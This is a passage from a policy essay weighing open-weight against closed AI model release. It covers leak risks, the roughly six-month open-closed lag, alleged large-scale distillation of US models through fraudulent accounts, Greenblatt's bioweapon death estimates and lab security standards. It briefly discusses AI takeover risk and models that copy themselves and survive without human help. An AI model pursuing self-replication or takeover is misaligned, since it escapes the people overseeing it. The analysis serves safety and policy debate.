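If the risk of a leak is 2% a month, the model has a better than one-in-three chance of leaking within 24 months, but secrecy prevents nearly 19 of those months of public availability on average. If the risk is 20% a month, secrecy prevents only about four, and the parity claim is close to true.

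The monthly risk of a leak for guarded flagship models is probably nearer 2% than 20%. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each run a 20% monthly risk of a public leak for the past two years, the chance of no leaks would have been 0.8^72, or about one in ten million. At 2% it would have been 23%. This calculation assumes that the three companies' risks are independent. It also covers only public leaks, so it doesn't rule out that a state has secretly copied all three companies' models.

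The value of a month's delay depends on what people do with it. In cybersecurity they can do a lot, because a developer can let defenders use a new model first to find and fix flaws. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time" for defenders. But defenders also have to install the fixes quickly. According to *Open-weight models*, a page listing work by the research group Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release.

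Delay helps much less when one early copy is enough to do the harm. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model in its first month, keeping it from the public for another 23 months doesn't protect the people the service spies on. And someone who has learned from a leaked model how to make a pathogen will still know how after the model is obsolete.

### How soon an equal open model arrives

Secrecy also loses much of its value once another developer publishes an equally capable model. On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. It had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

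Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This is a fairly lenient test of catching up, and the average lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher estimated score. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones, and closed labs don't always release their best models.

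*How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, shows the same pattern. It puts the gap at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

AISI found a lag in hacking ability of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. By October, Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. These estimates use different tests, so the increase since July may not be real, but about half a year is a reasonable summary of the lag.

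The last column of the table shows how much a six-month lag reduces the value of secrecy. With a 2% monthly leak risk, keeping the model closed prevents about 5.6 months of public availability, compared with nearly 19 without the lag. Even perfect security would prevent only six months. Rival releases reduce the value of secrecy far more than leaks do, at least at that leak rate, and defenders of open weights would do better to talk about the lag than about theft.

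But the lag is short only because other developers choose to publish. If every company held back models above some level of danger, the lag would be longer. The argument shows that one company can't achieve much alone, which is partly why Amodei says safety testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-designed biological weapons.

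### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or copying a model from its outputs, may be one reason the lag is short. On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and reports that they had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

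The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, Defense One reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Anthropic had already reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare.

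Several of the accused companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish weights, so abilities they copy from a closed American model can end up in a file that anyone can download. This is better evidence than the LLaMA and Miqu leaks that closed models don't stay exclusive, because it involves the leading labs' current products.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models lack the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Amodei thinks distillation can bring China within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The number of exchanges with the original model also doesn't show how much of a new model's ability came from them.

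Developers can also make distillation harder because it goes through their own service, where they can ban accounts and limit what the model outputs. A filter that blocks answers about pathogens also keeps those answers out of the copier's training data, although general skill in biology may carry over. Developers lose these controls over a model once they publish its weights.

Unlike Amodei, Zuckerberg defends distillation. He writes in his August 2026 essay that "you can learn from anything you can observe" is a principle worth protecting. He thinks the US can't lead in open models if it forbids its own developers to learn from others.

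### Whether half a year is enough

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months. He takes some comfort from this when he considers the risk that AI systems themselves turn against people. If closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued the goals people intended, and open ones were dangerous, people would have six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. The closed models would probably stay ahead after that too. But this depends on the closed models being aligned, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI.

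Nevo puts less weight on the fact that stolen models go out of date. He told Rodriguez and Harris that if a model can be used to do something terrible, he doesn't much care that its developer has a more capable one a few months later. He accepts that going out of date matters more in economic competition between countries, but he thinks a theft might give the thief years of advantage even there.

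Alexander and Nevo can both be right, because they are concerned with different dangers. Alexander's argument works when a stronger model can stop a weaker one, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before the weaker model can exploit them. Nevo is concerned with harm that a better model elsewhere can't undo. A released pathogen is the obvious example, because Amodei thinks a defence would take years to develop. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, people will be unprotected for most of that time, whether or not anyone has stolen the closed one.

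### When the danger justifies secrecy

None of this matters much for a model that can't do serious harm. If such a model leaks, the developer loses money but the public is no worse off, and if the developer publishes it, people get something useful. For this reason, RAND's security study excluded models whose weights don't need protecting. RAND wrote that decisions to publish future models should depend on "whether their risks justify controlling access to them", which is a separate question from whether someone might steal the weights.

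The two questions do interact, as another invented example shows. Suppose each month of public availability does two units of harm, and an official release also brings one unit of benefit a month. Suppose too that a leaked copy brings no benefit, which favours the case for release. The example also ignores the good a closed model does through its developer's service.

Over 24 months, publishing the model causes a net 24 units of harm. Keeping it closed causes about 40 if the monthly risk of a leak is 20%, so publishing is better than guarding it badly. But if the monthly risk is 2%, keeping it closed causes only about 10. A developer should choose that level of security over publishing if it costs less than the difference, about 14 units.

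If releasing a model would do more good than harm, publishing it would be the best choice however likely a leak is. The likelihood of a leak can therefore justify release only when the model would do more harm than good in public hands and its developer can't or won't secure it properly.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is one of the few people who have put numbers on the harm. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that publishing models with this ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

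Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt assumes Covid-19 killed about 30 million people and thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would give 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33% or some chance of a worse pandemic. He calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

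At $1 million to $10 million per life, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. Considering only these costs and benefits, he would judge release harmful.

Yet he doesn't think people worried about AI takeover should campaign against release at this level. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study a model's internals and retrain it freely, which he expects to help safety research. He also thinks open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that danger by one part in 16,000 would therefore save as many lives in expectation as a year of open release would take.

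The argument is weakest on whether open release reduces the danger at all. Greenblatt admits it could also speed up AI development outside the big companies, which he thinks would probably be bad. A commenter on his post objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open DeepSeek models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, a company could publish its small models and keep the most capable one closed, and researchers would lose little. Greenblatt also says that giving researchers better access to closed models would make open weights much less valuable.

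He doesn't campaign for release either, describing it as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three. Better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, though not once AI can substantially help with research into new bioweapons.

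His estimate compares open release with a world in which closed models have good safeguards and the dangerous weights stay private, so the claim that closed weights leak too affects it directly. With the invented 2% monthly leak risk, the closed model would be public for an expected 5.2 of the 24 months. Leaks would therefore reduce the advantage of staying closed but leave most of it, since at his death rate 5.2 months means about 43,000 expected deaths over the two years, compared with 200,000 if the weights are published.

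Greenblatt thinks publishing weights will probably become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that substantially speed up research into new bioweapons, but thinks publishing their weights would probably be bad too.

Open models may already have reached the level that prompted his post. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, at 151.6 on its general index, compared with 143.4 for Claude Opus 4. The index doesn't measure skill with viruses, so the comparison is only suggestive. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with.

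### Other places to draw the line

Alexander is neutral about open weights for now. He thinks they probably can't last, but he would let people learn that from experience. Since he expects the first disaster to bring a ban anyway, he thinks campaigners should save their effort for dangers that give no early warning, which in his view include AI takeover but not criminal hacking. He and Greenblatt both think a fight with the supporters of open weights isn't worth the political damage.

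Amodei would use his proposed safety tests to decide which models can be released, and he welcomes industry plans that exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. His statement for Anthropic doesn't specify what result should stop a release. The same result could reasonably stop an open release but not a closed one, since the developer of a closed model can add filters and watch for misuse. Testers would have to remove an open model's refusals to see what it can do without them.

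Zuckerberg also acknowledged on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in AI capabilities might make open release unsafe, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. In 2025 he qualified his support for open-sourcing, writing that superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability, would raise "novel safety concerns".

Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay is more confident, but he still promises to release only "some" open models. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that Meta was releasing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would later release those of a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

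In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs keeping the powerful models they train for themselves. He reasons that many people with capable systems can check one another, but no one can check a single superintelligence with no rivals. This is a serious argument against hoarding models, but sharing them doesn't require open weights. A company can give billions of people access through its own service, which is how most of what Zuckerberg promises, including free personal agents, would reach people.

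He recommends humility about biological risk because there are few precedents, and says Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. That is sensible advice for a closed service, but a later change of strategy would come too late for open-weight models that have already been published.

### Guarding what is too dangerous to publish

If a company says its model is too dangerous to publish, defenders of open weights can fairly demand that it protect the weights against the people it is worried about.

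Google DeepMind (2025) tied security against theft to a model's capabilities by recommending security levels for the capability thresholds in its safety policy. Version 3.1 of that policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April. For misuse risks, it raises the security standard to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes. This standard is RAND's second level with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

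The Level 2+ standard addresses the fear of criminals and terrorists reasonably well, provided Google meets it. It doesn't answer Zuckerberg's point about foreign intelligence services, because stopping them would take at least RAND's fourth level. A state that stole a model probably wouldn't share it with terrorists, but anyone who opposes release because of hostile states can't rely on Level 2+ to keep the weights from those states.

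Competition might lead a company to stop short of stronger protection. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that since February 2026, some of Anthropic's security commitments have depended on other companies matching them. Anthropic argues that it might otherwise fall behind, which would be bad for safety. That may be a good reason not to slow down alone, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still applies its ASL-3 protections to all its models and recommends RAND's fourth level to the industry.
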